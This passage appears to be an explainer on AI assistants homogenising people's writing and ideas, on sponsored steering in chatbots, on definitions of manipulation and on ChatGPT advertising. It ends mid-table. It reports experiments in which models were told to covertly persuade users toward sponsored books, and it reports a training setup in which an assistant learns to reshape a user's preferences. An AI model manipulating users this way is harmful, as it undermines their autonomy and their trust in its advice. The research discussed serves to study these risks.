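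cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of the arrow a. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means the texts have no measured similarity. A higher average over all pairs of texts means less collective diversity.

Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The first shows how much a toast is about childhood, and the second shows how much it is about adult life. Guests rate each toast out of 10.

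| Speaker | Toast without AI | Rating | Toast with AI | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's brother | (5, 0) | 5 | (5, 0) | 6 |
| Beth's brother | (3, 4) | 6 | (4, 3) | 7 |
| Carla's brother | (0, 5) | 4 | (3, 4) | 8 |

Without AI, the similarities between the three pairs of toasts are 0.6, 0 and 0.8, averaging 0.47. With AI, they are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, averaging 0.79. The toasts are much more alike with AI, though each one is also better.

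Some researchers instead compare each text with the average of all the others. Scores also depend on the embedding model and the task, so a 0.45 in one experiment and a 0.75 in another don't show which group's work was more varied. Scores are mainly useful for comparisons within one experiment, and even there they don't separate similar ideas from similar wording, because both affect the embedding.

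### Better stories that resemble each other

Most later work builds on an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They asked people to write short stories online and gave some of them story ideas from a language model. Evaluators found the stories with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But the AI-assisted stories were also more similar to each other than the stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with AI while the group produces a narrower range of stories.

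Lennart Meincke and two colleagues reanalysed data from a brainstorming experiment by Lee and Chung and reported in 2025 that only 6% of the toy ideas people produced with ChatGPT were unique. This figure depends heavily on how similar two ideas must be to count as the same, so it is better evidence that many people had overlapping ideas than of exactly how many did.

Convergence can also change some people's writing more than others'. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, gave 118 people from India and the United States writing tasks about their own culture, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led the Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles, which changed both what they wrote and how they wrote it. The Americans gained more efficiency than the Indians did.

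In their review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) attribute the common patterns in models' output to training text that over-represents English speakers and richer countries. They therefore expect people's writing to drift towards those groups' norms rather than towards a neutral middle. They also expect the drift to reinforce itself as people absorb these patterns into their own writing.

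### Whether the AI supplies the idea or the wording

An assistant can help someone decide what to say or help them say it. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, separated these two kinds of help. In March 2026 they recruited 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers, and asked each for four metaphors. For one of these, the writers described what it felt like to sit through the most boring class they had ever had and added a short explanation.

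Some writers worked alone. Others first saw five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o, which they could copy, adapt or ignore. A third group had to invent their own metaphor and then saw five AI suggestions for the explanation only. The researchers measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic in the same group. Higher numbers mean the metaphors were more alike:

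| Writers | No AI | AI suggested metaphors | AI suggested explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

AI metaphors made the set of metaphors clearly more alike. AI help with the explanations had no detectable effect on the metaphors. When working alone, non-native speakers produced a more varied set than native speakers did. With AI metaphors, the difference between the two groups was too small to detect, but a direct test of whether the difference had shrunk was inconclusive.

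Including the explanations in the measurement changes the result. The work of writers who had help with their explanations then looked more alike than that of writers who worked alone, and no less alike than that of writers who had seen AI metaphors. So their prose became more similar, though their ideas stayed varied.

A much larger analysis by Zhivar Sourati's team, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, points the same way. The team studied more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles and political speeches. They also had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, all now old models, rewrite thousands of human-written texts. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), rewriting reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%, but in 87% of cases the rewritten text scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original.

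If the brother already knows he wants to tell the bicycle story in his toast, he can probably get help with the wording without changing what he says, though the toast may still sound like other people's.

Dong and Yakura also found that writers have a reason to take the AI's ideas. They had 351 people rate the metaphors without telling them how each was produced. Raters found the AI's metaphors more fitting and better explained, whether the writers were native or non-native speakers. For native speakers, the AI's metaphors were also rated more novel and surprising. Most of the gain in novelty went to the weakest metaphors, and the best ones gained little. Help with explanations improved native speakers' ratings but made no clear difference, on average, to non-native speakers' ratings. Non-native speakers who want good ratings therefore do best by using the AI's metaphors, which also makes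 everyone's metaphors more alike.

### Three causes of sameness

Several things could produce these results. A model may give nearly everyone the same answer, rival models may give similar answers, and users may accept whatever they see first.

An example with invented numbers shows how these causes combine. Suppose a model writes about bicycle lessons in 60% of toasts, a long car journey in 30% and a burnt cake in 10%. If two brothers each accept the model's first draft, the chance that they tell the same story is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46.

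| Situation | Chance that the two stories match |
|---|---|
| Same model, both accept the first draft | 0.46 |
| Same model, but it picks the three stories equally often | 0.33 |
| One brother uses a rival model with the same habits | 0.46 |
| One brother uses a rival model with the opposite habits (10%, 30%, 60%) | 0.21 |
| Same model, but each brother accepts its draft only half the time and otherwise tells a story nobody else has | 0.12 |

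Using a rival model makes people's work less alike only if that model tends to make different choices. It may not, since coding agents from rival companies nearly always made the same default choices. If two brothers each reject the AI's draft half the time, the chance that their stories match falls to a quarter, because the stories match only if both accept.

How an assistant works with people could affect how readily they accept its ideas. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared people's ideas before and after they worked with an assistant. Ideas became less varied when the assistant made suggestions or led the exchange, but not when it was in a question mode. The analysis was exploratory, so this result is tentative.

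### The Artificial Hivemind

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models themselves give a narrow range of answers. The researchers collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, chose 100 of them, and gathered 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

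In one example, researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. When they plotted the answers in two dimensions, they saw two groups, a larger one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, a re-evaluation by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (September 2026), disputes three parts of this.

Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object to the baseline Jiang and colleagues used, which was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a length and a tone, so they would score much higher than that even if their ideas had nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to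 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8.

In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8, still two to three times as many. The better baseline therefore removes much, but not all, of the apparent convergence.

Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the description of the time metaphors as two groups. They collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and had another model label what each one compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and the weaver in 13.6%. Rarer comparisons included a glacier and a candle. In the original researchers' data, which covered 43 models, the river appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in 3.3%. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

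The models still don't look varied after this correction. Of the new answers, 617 used a single metaphor, and in 85% of those it was the river. Two of them picked at random would both use it about 72% of the time (0.85²). People might often choose the river too, since the comparison goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, but nobody knows how often.

The last dispute is about how to make answers more varied. Jiang and colleagues had tried min-p sampling, a way of picking words meant to increase variety, and found that most of the similarity remained. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the paper as concluding that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". They reply that the failure of one sampling method isn't evidence about prompts, which the paper didn't test. They tried five rewordings of the metaphor request, such as telling the model that it was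 a poet known for startling imagery, and all five made the answers more varied by their measures.

With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea made up about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify, down from 48%. But the number of different ideas did not reliably rise, and the researchers did not check whether the answers were good.

The disagreement over prompts may be smaller than it looks. Another version of the *Artificial Hivemind* paper calls methods that don't require retraining "an important part of the solution", but still argues for changes in training because users would otherwise have to find and apply those methods themselves. A user who types "Write a toast for my sister's wedding" gets the default response, even if another prompt would have worked better. But the company running the assistant could add a better prompt for everyone without retraining the model.

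### Comparing models with people

Neither side of that dispute measured how varied people's answers are. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, measured this for three other tasks: writing very short stories, writing slogans for a new smartphone and coming up with unusual uses for everyday objects. They divided the diversity of a model's answers by the diversity of people's answers to the same task, so a ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's.

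GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all had ratios below 1 on every task. The lowest was 0.18, for GPT-5.4's slogans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.31 on the task about uses for objects.

The gap was much smaller when the researchers sorted answers to the object task by underlying idea, so that two ways of describing a doorstop counted as one use. The ratios rose to between 0.72 and 0.94, but the models still repeated themselves more than people did.

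The human baseline in such comparisons is also getting harder to measure. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few human answers online but set them aside because they suspected that AI had written most of them. If some of Azad and Baten's slogan writers also used AI, the human slogans were probably more alike as a result, and the true gap is wider than the measured one.

### How sameness grows as more people use AI

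These comparisons cover models on their own, but people don't all use an assistant, and those who do rarely copy everything. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, studied in November 2026 what happens as the share of users rises. If x is the share of people using the assistant, the diversity of everyone's work taken together is:

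D(x) = (1 − x)² × D(unaided) + x² × D(aided) + 2x(1 − x) × D(mixed)

D(unaided) is the average difference between the work of two people who both work alone, D(aided) is the same for two people who both use the assistant, and D(mixed) is for one of each. The weights are the chances of picking each kind of pair at random. The table uses invented values of 0.6 for unaided pairs and 0.3 for aided pairs:

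| Share using the assistant | Diversity if mixed pairs differ by 0.6 | Diversity if mixed pairs differ by 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

As more people adopt an assistant, the diversity of their work barely changes at first, because few pairs of people both use it, and then falls faster. Diversity can rise for a while if the assistant's ideas are unlike what people come up with alone. Someone who measured the effect when a fifth of people used the assistant could easily conclude that it was harmless.

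Nguyen and colleagues collected 50 answers for each task and each way of working. Some tasks asked for a very short story, and others asked for a creative hypothesis, such as why the stars might be disappearing one by one. One person suggested that an artist was erasing them, and another that aliens were draining their energy. The AI's examples all involved dark matter or something similar.

Diversity fell most steeply when people copied the AI's answer. It fell less when a person finished the AI's draft or the AI finished a person's draft, but in both cases, work was still less diverse when everyone used the AI than when people worked alone. Quality generally improved as more people used the AI.

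The researchers also tried having the AI supply ideas for people to write up. Hypotheses produced this way were more varied than those of people working alone, and stories were only slightly less varied. Having people supply the ideas and the AI write the answer preserved less diversity.

This looks like the opposite of the metaphor experiment, where the AI's ideas made the answers more alike. Part of the difference probably comes from how similarity was measured. Nguyen and colleagues compared whole answers, so AI prose made the answers look more alike, just as it did when Dong and Yakura included the explanations. The difference may also come from how much work was left to people, though this is only a guess. A suggested metaphor can go straight into the answer, whereas someone given a story idea still has to write the story. The evidence doesn't settle whether AI ideas by themselves make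 work more alike.

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) gives another example of how AI ideas can help, by adding variety where people are already copying each other. Participants brainstormed after seeing ideas from earlier participants, and some groups also saw ideas from ChatGPT. The ideas converged over time in groups that saw only other people's ideas, but were more varied in groups that saw many AI ideas.

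Nguyen and colleagues simulated adoption by mixing answers from separate groups, so their participants, unlike real users, neither chose whether to use AI nor saw other people's work. People may also keep some of the habits they pick up from AI. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), participants who had received a list of strategies from a model still produced more similar ideas after the help stopped than participants who had never had any. A list of ready-made ideas had no such detectable effect.

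### Product ideas

Companies care about having diverse ideas because they usually need only one excellent idea for a new product and can throw the others away. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* that how good the best idea in a batch is depends on the number of ideas, their average quality, and how much their quality varies.

Suppose people's ideas score 50 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and an AI's ideas score 55 with a standard deviation of 7. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 human ideas will score about 75 and the best of 100 AI ideas about 73, despite the AI's higher average. The AI can catch up by producing more, since the best of 1,000 AI ideas will score about 78.

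Terwiesch and colleagues compared GPT-4's ideas with people's ideas for products under $50 that college students might buy. The AI's ideas scored higher on customers' intention to buy and were seven times as likely to be among the best 10%. Having an AI reword the human ideas made no meaningful difference, so the AI's advantage did not come from better wording.

But the AI's ideas were slightly less novel and much more alike. The researchers found lower diversity again in data from three earlier experiments, with differences ranging from small to very large.

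In this case the company didn't need variety to get good ideas. Ideas can be alike in content and still vary a lot in quality. Sameness would be a problem if several companies asked the same assistant, or if the best product lay in an area its suggestions rarely cover.

del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, review research on AI and work and report the same trade-off between individual and collective creativity across several fields.

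### Ways to keep work varied

The simplest way to make AI suggestions more varied is to write a better prompt. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) compared 35 prompts for GPT-4. Without special instructions, the model's ideas were less varied than those of groups of people. With chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to work through a problem in steps, they were nearly as varied. The estimated number of different ideas the model could produce rose from about 3,700 to 4,700.

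Another method is to give the model a different persona each time. Azad and Baten had models answer as people with different combinations of personality traits, which raised the ratio for GPT-5.4's slogans from 0.18 to 0.93 and helped in eight of their nine combinations of model and task. Personas worked less well in the metaphor experiment, where Dong and Yakura gave three models personas based on the real writers' backgrounds. Among the sets that used the default settings and only English, the most varied had about three-quarters of the diversity of what people wrote without AI.

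Combining models can also make work more varied. Nguyen and colleagues used five models and a range of personas, and most arrangements produced more varied work than a single model without personas. Terwiesch and colleagues also increased diversity by pooling ideas from several companies' models. Newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's. When the AI generated 1,000 ideas instead of 100, they covered almost as wide a range as people's ideas, but the AI still had difficulty reaching some areas that people explored.

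In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) analyzed the work of 247 people who each wrote two short essays alone, with one assistant, or with both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The two assistants had different jobs, such as raising counterarguments and checking the evidence. The average similarity between ideas in the essays was 0.735 for people working alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two.

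Essays written with one or two assistants were better than those written with none. The difference between one assistant and two could be due to chance (p = 0.065), and the experiment can't show whether the second model or the division of labour helped. People with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

Users can also write down their own ideas before turning to a model. In the earlier experiment, people who wrote three ideas first ended up with wording less like the model's. Dong and Yakura suggest that non-native speakers could think in their own language and translate at the end. In their experiment, 37% of the non-native speakers with AI help chose to work with it in their own language, and their metaphors were the most varied. This evidence is weak because the writers chose which language to use and the differences were small.

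Few users have a reason to take this trouble, since each benefits from a good answer and hardly notices that it resembles someone else's. Companies that run assistants could build in the variety instead, for example by having the assistant pick a persona at random, so that one brother gets the bicycle story and another gets the car journey. Speeches across the country would become more varied, but the assistant would still be choosing each man's story.

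### When it matters that work is alike

Convergence is harmless when a question has one right answer, such as how to convert miles to kilometres. Convergence can also be useful when people need to work together. Programmers can read each other's code more easily if their assistants name things the same way, even if the names are arbitrary.

Azad and Baten propose a formula for the cost in other cases:

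cost = γ × (1 − e^(−XΔ))

In this formula, γ is how much it matters to be distinctive, X is the number of other people using the same model for the same task, and Δ is how much more alike the model's answers are than people's. For GPT-5.4's slogans, Δ was 0.331. A company would lose about 28% of the value of having a distinctive slogan with one other user, and about 96% with ten. The formula's exact shape is an assumption, but its two extremes make sense. For example, if nobody cares about being distinctive, γ is zero and sameness causes no loss.

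Similarity matters less in a wedding toast. The guests hear the bicycle story once, so they don't care if someone told a similar one in another town. They would care if the bride's two brothers used the same assistant and gave similar toasts.

Plans can be a different case, because people may compete for the same thing. If an assistant sends thousands of visitors who ask for a weekend itinerary to the same small restaurant, the plan becomes worse for everyone who follows it. None of the experiments above tested plans like this.

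Sameness also matters when readers want to learn something about the writer. In the *Nature Human Behaviour* analysis, computer models were on average six percentage points less accurate at identifying writers' personal characteristics after an AI had rewritten their texts. Some writers may welcome that, especially if they don't want strangers to guess their age or background. But it is a problem for psychologists who look for signs of mental illness in people's writing, and for colleges that read application essays to learn about applicants.

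## Steering by an assistant that serves someone else

The company behind the brother's assistant gains nothing if he tells the bicycle story at the wedding, but it might gain a good deal from which wedding present he buys. Suppose he types "Help me find a present for my sister, something for the kitchen". He hasn't decided on the object, brand, price or shop, so the assistant can choose any of them to suit a sponsor who pays the company, without contradicting him.

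The more a shopper leaves open in his request, the more easily an assistant can steer him towards sponsored products. Suppose a fifth of the products in an online shop, chosen at random, have a sponsor. If he asks for a pan and 20 products fit, the chance that at least one is sponsored is about 99% (1 − 0.8²⁰). If he adds a colour and a price limit and only five fit, the chance is 67%, and if he names the exact pan he wants, it is 20%. Whenever a sponsored product fits, the assistant can recommend it and still do everything he asked. He would notice if he asked for a blue pan and was offered a red one, but he can't notice a departure from a preference he hasn't formed.

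### Steering people towards sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well this works on 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person picked one book to receive from 5,495 Kindle titles, which cost $7.40 on average. Of the books it showed, the software randomly designated a fifth as sponsored, without telling anyone.

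One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top of each page of results. The other four groups chatted with an assistant that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each time the assistant searched the catalogue, it received the five books that best matched its query, one of which was sponsored. On average, the sponsored book therefore matched about as well as the other four.

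In the chat placement group, the assistant showed the sponsored book first but described all the books neutrally. In the persuasion group, the researchers also told the model to nudge people towards sponsored books. The labelled group had the same persuasive assistant, but the researchers warned them that it would promote some products, and each of those products carried a "Sponsored" label. In the subtle group, the researchers told the model to persuade people without letting them notice.

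| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books | Change in share keeping their book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Labelled | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Subtle | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The search page had no detectable effect on how often people chose sponsored books, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. Chat placement did not detectably increase sponsored choices over search. Instructing the models to persuade added about 34 sponsored choices for every 100 people compared with chat placement. The five models did not differ detectably from one another.

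The warning and labels lowered the figure by 5.7 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.47). Salvi and colleagues chose group sizes that could detect differences of about 10 points, so labels may help a little even though this study didn't detect it. They ran the labelled and subtle versions about two weeks after the other three, which makes comparisons between the two batches slightly less reliable. But more than half of the labelled group still chose a sponsored book, so the labels didn't cancel the effect. Warnings hadn't protected people from biased writing assistants either.

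The researchers compared the descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books to see how the models steered people. In the persuasion group, superlatives and emotional language were 96 points more common for sponsored books, and claims that a book suited the person's stated tastes were 65 points more common. Outright false claims were rare. The models also presented unsponsored books less favorably, with caveats and warnings 55 points more common and descriptions 67 words shorter on average.

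Conversations were most likely to end in a sponsored choice when the model added more caveats to the unsponsored books or described them more flatly. The models decided when to use these techniques, so this correlation may partly reflect who they were talking to. It is still what one would expect from people with half-formed intentions. Someone who wants "a good thriller" learns the options from the assistant and is unlikely to want a book that it covers in one dull sentence.

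### How few people noticed

After choosing, people said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The accuracy column in the table shows the share of the books they named that were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed nothing. Only 22.3% of the persuasion group and 14.6% of the subtle group reported any bias. Since 61.2% of the persuasion group chose a sponsored book, at least 39% of the group chose one and reported no bias. Among people who did notice bias, about 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

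The labelled group's score of 35.1% is harder to interpret. Everyone in that group had seen the labels, and some may have answered "no" because they didn't consider openly declared promotion to be bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but didn't use them to judge the chatbot's advice.

The researchers then offered everyone $1 in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no detectable differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues see the similar rates as a sign that persuasion produced real conviction. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book they had just chosen, so the rates may show only that participants didn't care much about the books. Steering might work less well for larger purchases, such as a car.

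Finally, the researchers explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and repeated the offer. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, a drop of roughly one-seventh, but hardly changed in the search group. It fell just as much in the labelled group, even though people there had known about the sponsorship from the start. They apparently learned something new from the debriefing, perhaps that the chatbot's advice had been slanted as well as its list.

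The experiment covered one cheap product and one session, so it can't show whether people grow more trusting or more suspicious over time. The promoted books were also chosen at random, whereas a real advertiser would try to match products to people, which could make the steering more effective.

### Hidden influence

Salvi and colleagues describe what their assistants did as manipulation. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, and the labelled group is a good test of their definitions because the promotion was open and still worked.

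In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), adds that online manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions.

By this definition, the subtle assistant was the most manipulative of the five, and the persuasion assistant was manipulative too. The search page might also count as manipulative, because nobody told its users why some books came first, though its influence was too small to detect.

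Whether the labelled assistant still manipulated users depends on what must be hidden for steering to count as manipulation. If it is the sponsorship, the labels ended the manipulation. If it is the method, the manipulation continued, because a "Sponsored" label on one book doesn't show that the model has added discouraging caveats to the other four.

Some forms of manipulation aren't hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as examples. When a teenager nags for a new phone, the parent knows what the teenager is trying to do. So an assistant could disclose everything and still be manipulating someone.

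### Bad reasons

Other definitions focus on what manipulation does to a person's reasoning. One is that manipulation bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Taken literally, this definition implies that none of the five groups was manipulated, because everyone read descriptions of books and chose between them.

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a broader definition of manipulation in 1996. He argued that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of them. For example, a belief should be true, and people should pay most attention to whatever matters most for the choice.

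An assistant that embellishes one book and gives the others short, discouraging descriptions works against both standards. The models in the labelled group did this almost exactly as often as those in the persuasion group, so by Noggle's definition the labels made almost no difference. The subtle assistant distorted people's picture of the books less, because the model toned down its techniques to avoid notice. It is therefore the mildest of the three persuasive assistants by Noggle's definition, but the worst if manipulation is defined as hidden influence. The neutral chat placement assistant probably isn't manipulative by either definition.

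Philosophers disagree about whose standards determine what counts as falling short. Noggle used the influencer's own standards, which are hard to apply to a language model that is following instructions. Moti Gorin's 2018 definition avoids this problem by treating manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. In the experiment, the software chose the sponsored books at random, so the models' extra praise did not depend on the books' merits. By Gorin's definition, all three persuasive assistants were therefore manipulative, which is a clearer result than the other definitions give.

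The encyclopedia notes that exaggeration probably works best on people who think they are getting objective advice, and many people use an assistant for that. A defender of advertising could reply that every salesman exaggerates and customers allow for it, and the encyclopedia cites Robert Arrington's 1982 argument that advertising very seldom manipulates people. But the labelled group had good reason to discount the chatbot's enthusiasm, and they don't seem to have discounted it by much.

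### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) sets out four dimensions on which an AI system's influence can be more or less manipulative. One is incentive, which a system has if changing people's behaviour helps it reach its objective. For instance, video recommendations may hold viewers' attention better if the viewers become more predictable.

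Intent is harder to define in a machine. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a definition that makes no claim about consciousness, under which a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective.

Applied to the five groups, and assuming that a real shop would earn money from its sponsors, the four dimensions give roughly these results:

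| Group | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, chat placement | Yes | The designer's only | High | Very small |
| Persuasion | Yes | Yes | High | Small |
| Labelled | Yes | Yes | Partial | Small |
| Subtle | Yes | Yes, including intent to hide it | Very high | Small |

The harm looks small because the sponsored books fitted people's requests about as well as the others did. Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is to people's autonomy, their ability to make their own choices, and the drop after debriefing suggests that some participants minded. Harm is a poor test for half-formed intentions anyway. No one can show that the brother ended up with the wrong present, because he didn't want any particular one before the assistant steered him.

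### Defaults that nobody intended

An assistant's ordinary defaults, such as the bicycle story, also influence people without their knowledge. But nobody chose that story to serve a purpose, and nobody profits from it. Its influence isn't manipulation under most of the definitions above, because they require intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats influence without intent as incidental.

A user can't tell from an assistant's answer whether it recommends a product by default or because someone paid for the recommendation. The coding agent that Ong and Vikati studied usually recommended the same payments product. Nothing in their study suggests that anyone paid for this, but a developer would have seen the same answer if someone had. The difference would show only if a much better product came along, because an unpaid default could change with the next model, while a paid one would stay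 until the money stopped.

In an in-between case, suppose a travel company discovers that its assistant usually suggests a hotel chain that pays commission, and decides not to change this. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several ways to attribute intent to an AI system, including by what its designers wanted or what the product is for. Another is to look at the effects that someone could have foreseen, as courts do in negligence cases. By that standard, the company is responsible for the steering once it knows about the pattern, even though it never asked for it. An assistant could also learn to influence users without any sponsor, because its training rewarded the results.

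Companies might defend such defaults by saying that the assistant has to suggest some hotel. Defenders of nudges similarly argue that a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a man named Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He uses the crowding to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse the deliberate shove. In the same way, an assistant has to suggest some present for the brother's sister, but that doesn't justify choosing one because it pays the company.

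### Advertising in assistants in late 2026

People already use AI assistants to shop. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30 to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025. Google has put ads in its AI search summaries since 2024.

ChatGPT provides the most detailed example. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called ads a "last resort", but on February 9, 2026, the company began testing them in the United States for adults on its free plan and its cheaper Go plan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads don't influence answers, that it labels them and keeps them visually separate, and that advertisers can't see people's chats. During the test, it kept ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

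OpenAI's ad business grew quickly. The Next Web (2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $100 million around the start of April. In May, the company was aiming for $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). The annual rate had reached $1 billion by August 31, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers and 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported 83 countries, and said there had been 20,000 advertisers in late August.

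EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one set of systems writes ChatGPT's answer and a separate set handles advertising. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries to find possible ads, and a language model reads the chat and nominates candidates. After checks on relevance and policy, an auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the answer.

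If this description is accurate, the 61% figure doesn't apply to ChatGPT's ads. Those ads are closer to what the chat placement group saw, with labels added, and placement alone had little effect on what people chose. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims to protect users.

Even when ads are kept separate from answers, advertisers can reach people who are still working out what they want. OpenAI tells advertisers that ChatGPT can help people "frame the decision, establish criteria" and get closer to acting. According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, the ad system interprets "multi-turn intent", or what the user wants as it emerges over several messages. When the brother asks about kitchen presents, the assistant might persuade him that a good pan should last for decades. OpenAI says an advertiser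 can't pay for that advice, but it can pay to show him an expensive pan underneath.

OpenAI is also testing something closer to what the labelled group experienced. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, which let someone who clicks an ad talk to an agent sponsored by that business. Users can ask the agent about a product's specifications and uses, and the test involves some American advertisers (최, 2026, *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, in Korean). OpenAI says it clearly marks these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers. Unlike the people in the labelled group, users know which business they are talking to and have chosen to click. But the agent still adapts its pitch to whatever they reveal, and the labelled group's results suggest that a label may offer little protection against that.

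Outsiders mostly have to trust that advertising doesn't influence an assistant's answers. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how users could trust a model's accuracy if a company had trained it to bring in advertising revenue. OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. Outsiders can't check this by reading the answers, because a paid default can look identical to an unpaid one. Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits of the instructions companies give their models.

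Advertisers can also reach an assistant without going through the company that runs it. AI agents often get information from outside tool servers, which connect them to shops, maps, databases and other services. *Ads for Agents* (November 2026) estimates that 496 of 87,958 such servers (0.56%) return ads to the agents that call them. The share is small, but an agent could pass on an advertiser's suggestion without the user seeing the ad. Agents in the simulated grocery shop usually kept what the shop had preselected, so some might well accept an advertiser's choice of pan.

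## Why training can reward changing what users want

The assistants that promoted books did so because researchers had told them to, but an assistant can also learn to steer people without anyone asking or paying for it. Developers often train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If the answers can also change what people rate highly, the model can raise its score either by giving users more of what they want or by making them easier to please.

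*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with her fast food, though the Alice who made the first request might be horrified. The assistant doesn't need to want anything for this to happen, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common whatever the reason for the high score.

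### Scores that depend on a changing person

Researchers usually model such a system as a Markov decision process, in which it acts step by step and one fixed rule scores each step. Carroll and colleagues let the scoring rule change with the person. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process and write it as M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the toast example |
|---|---|---|
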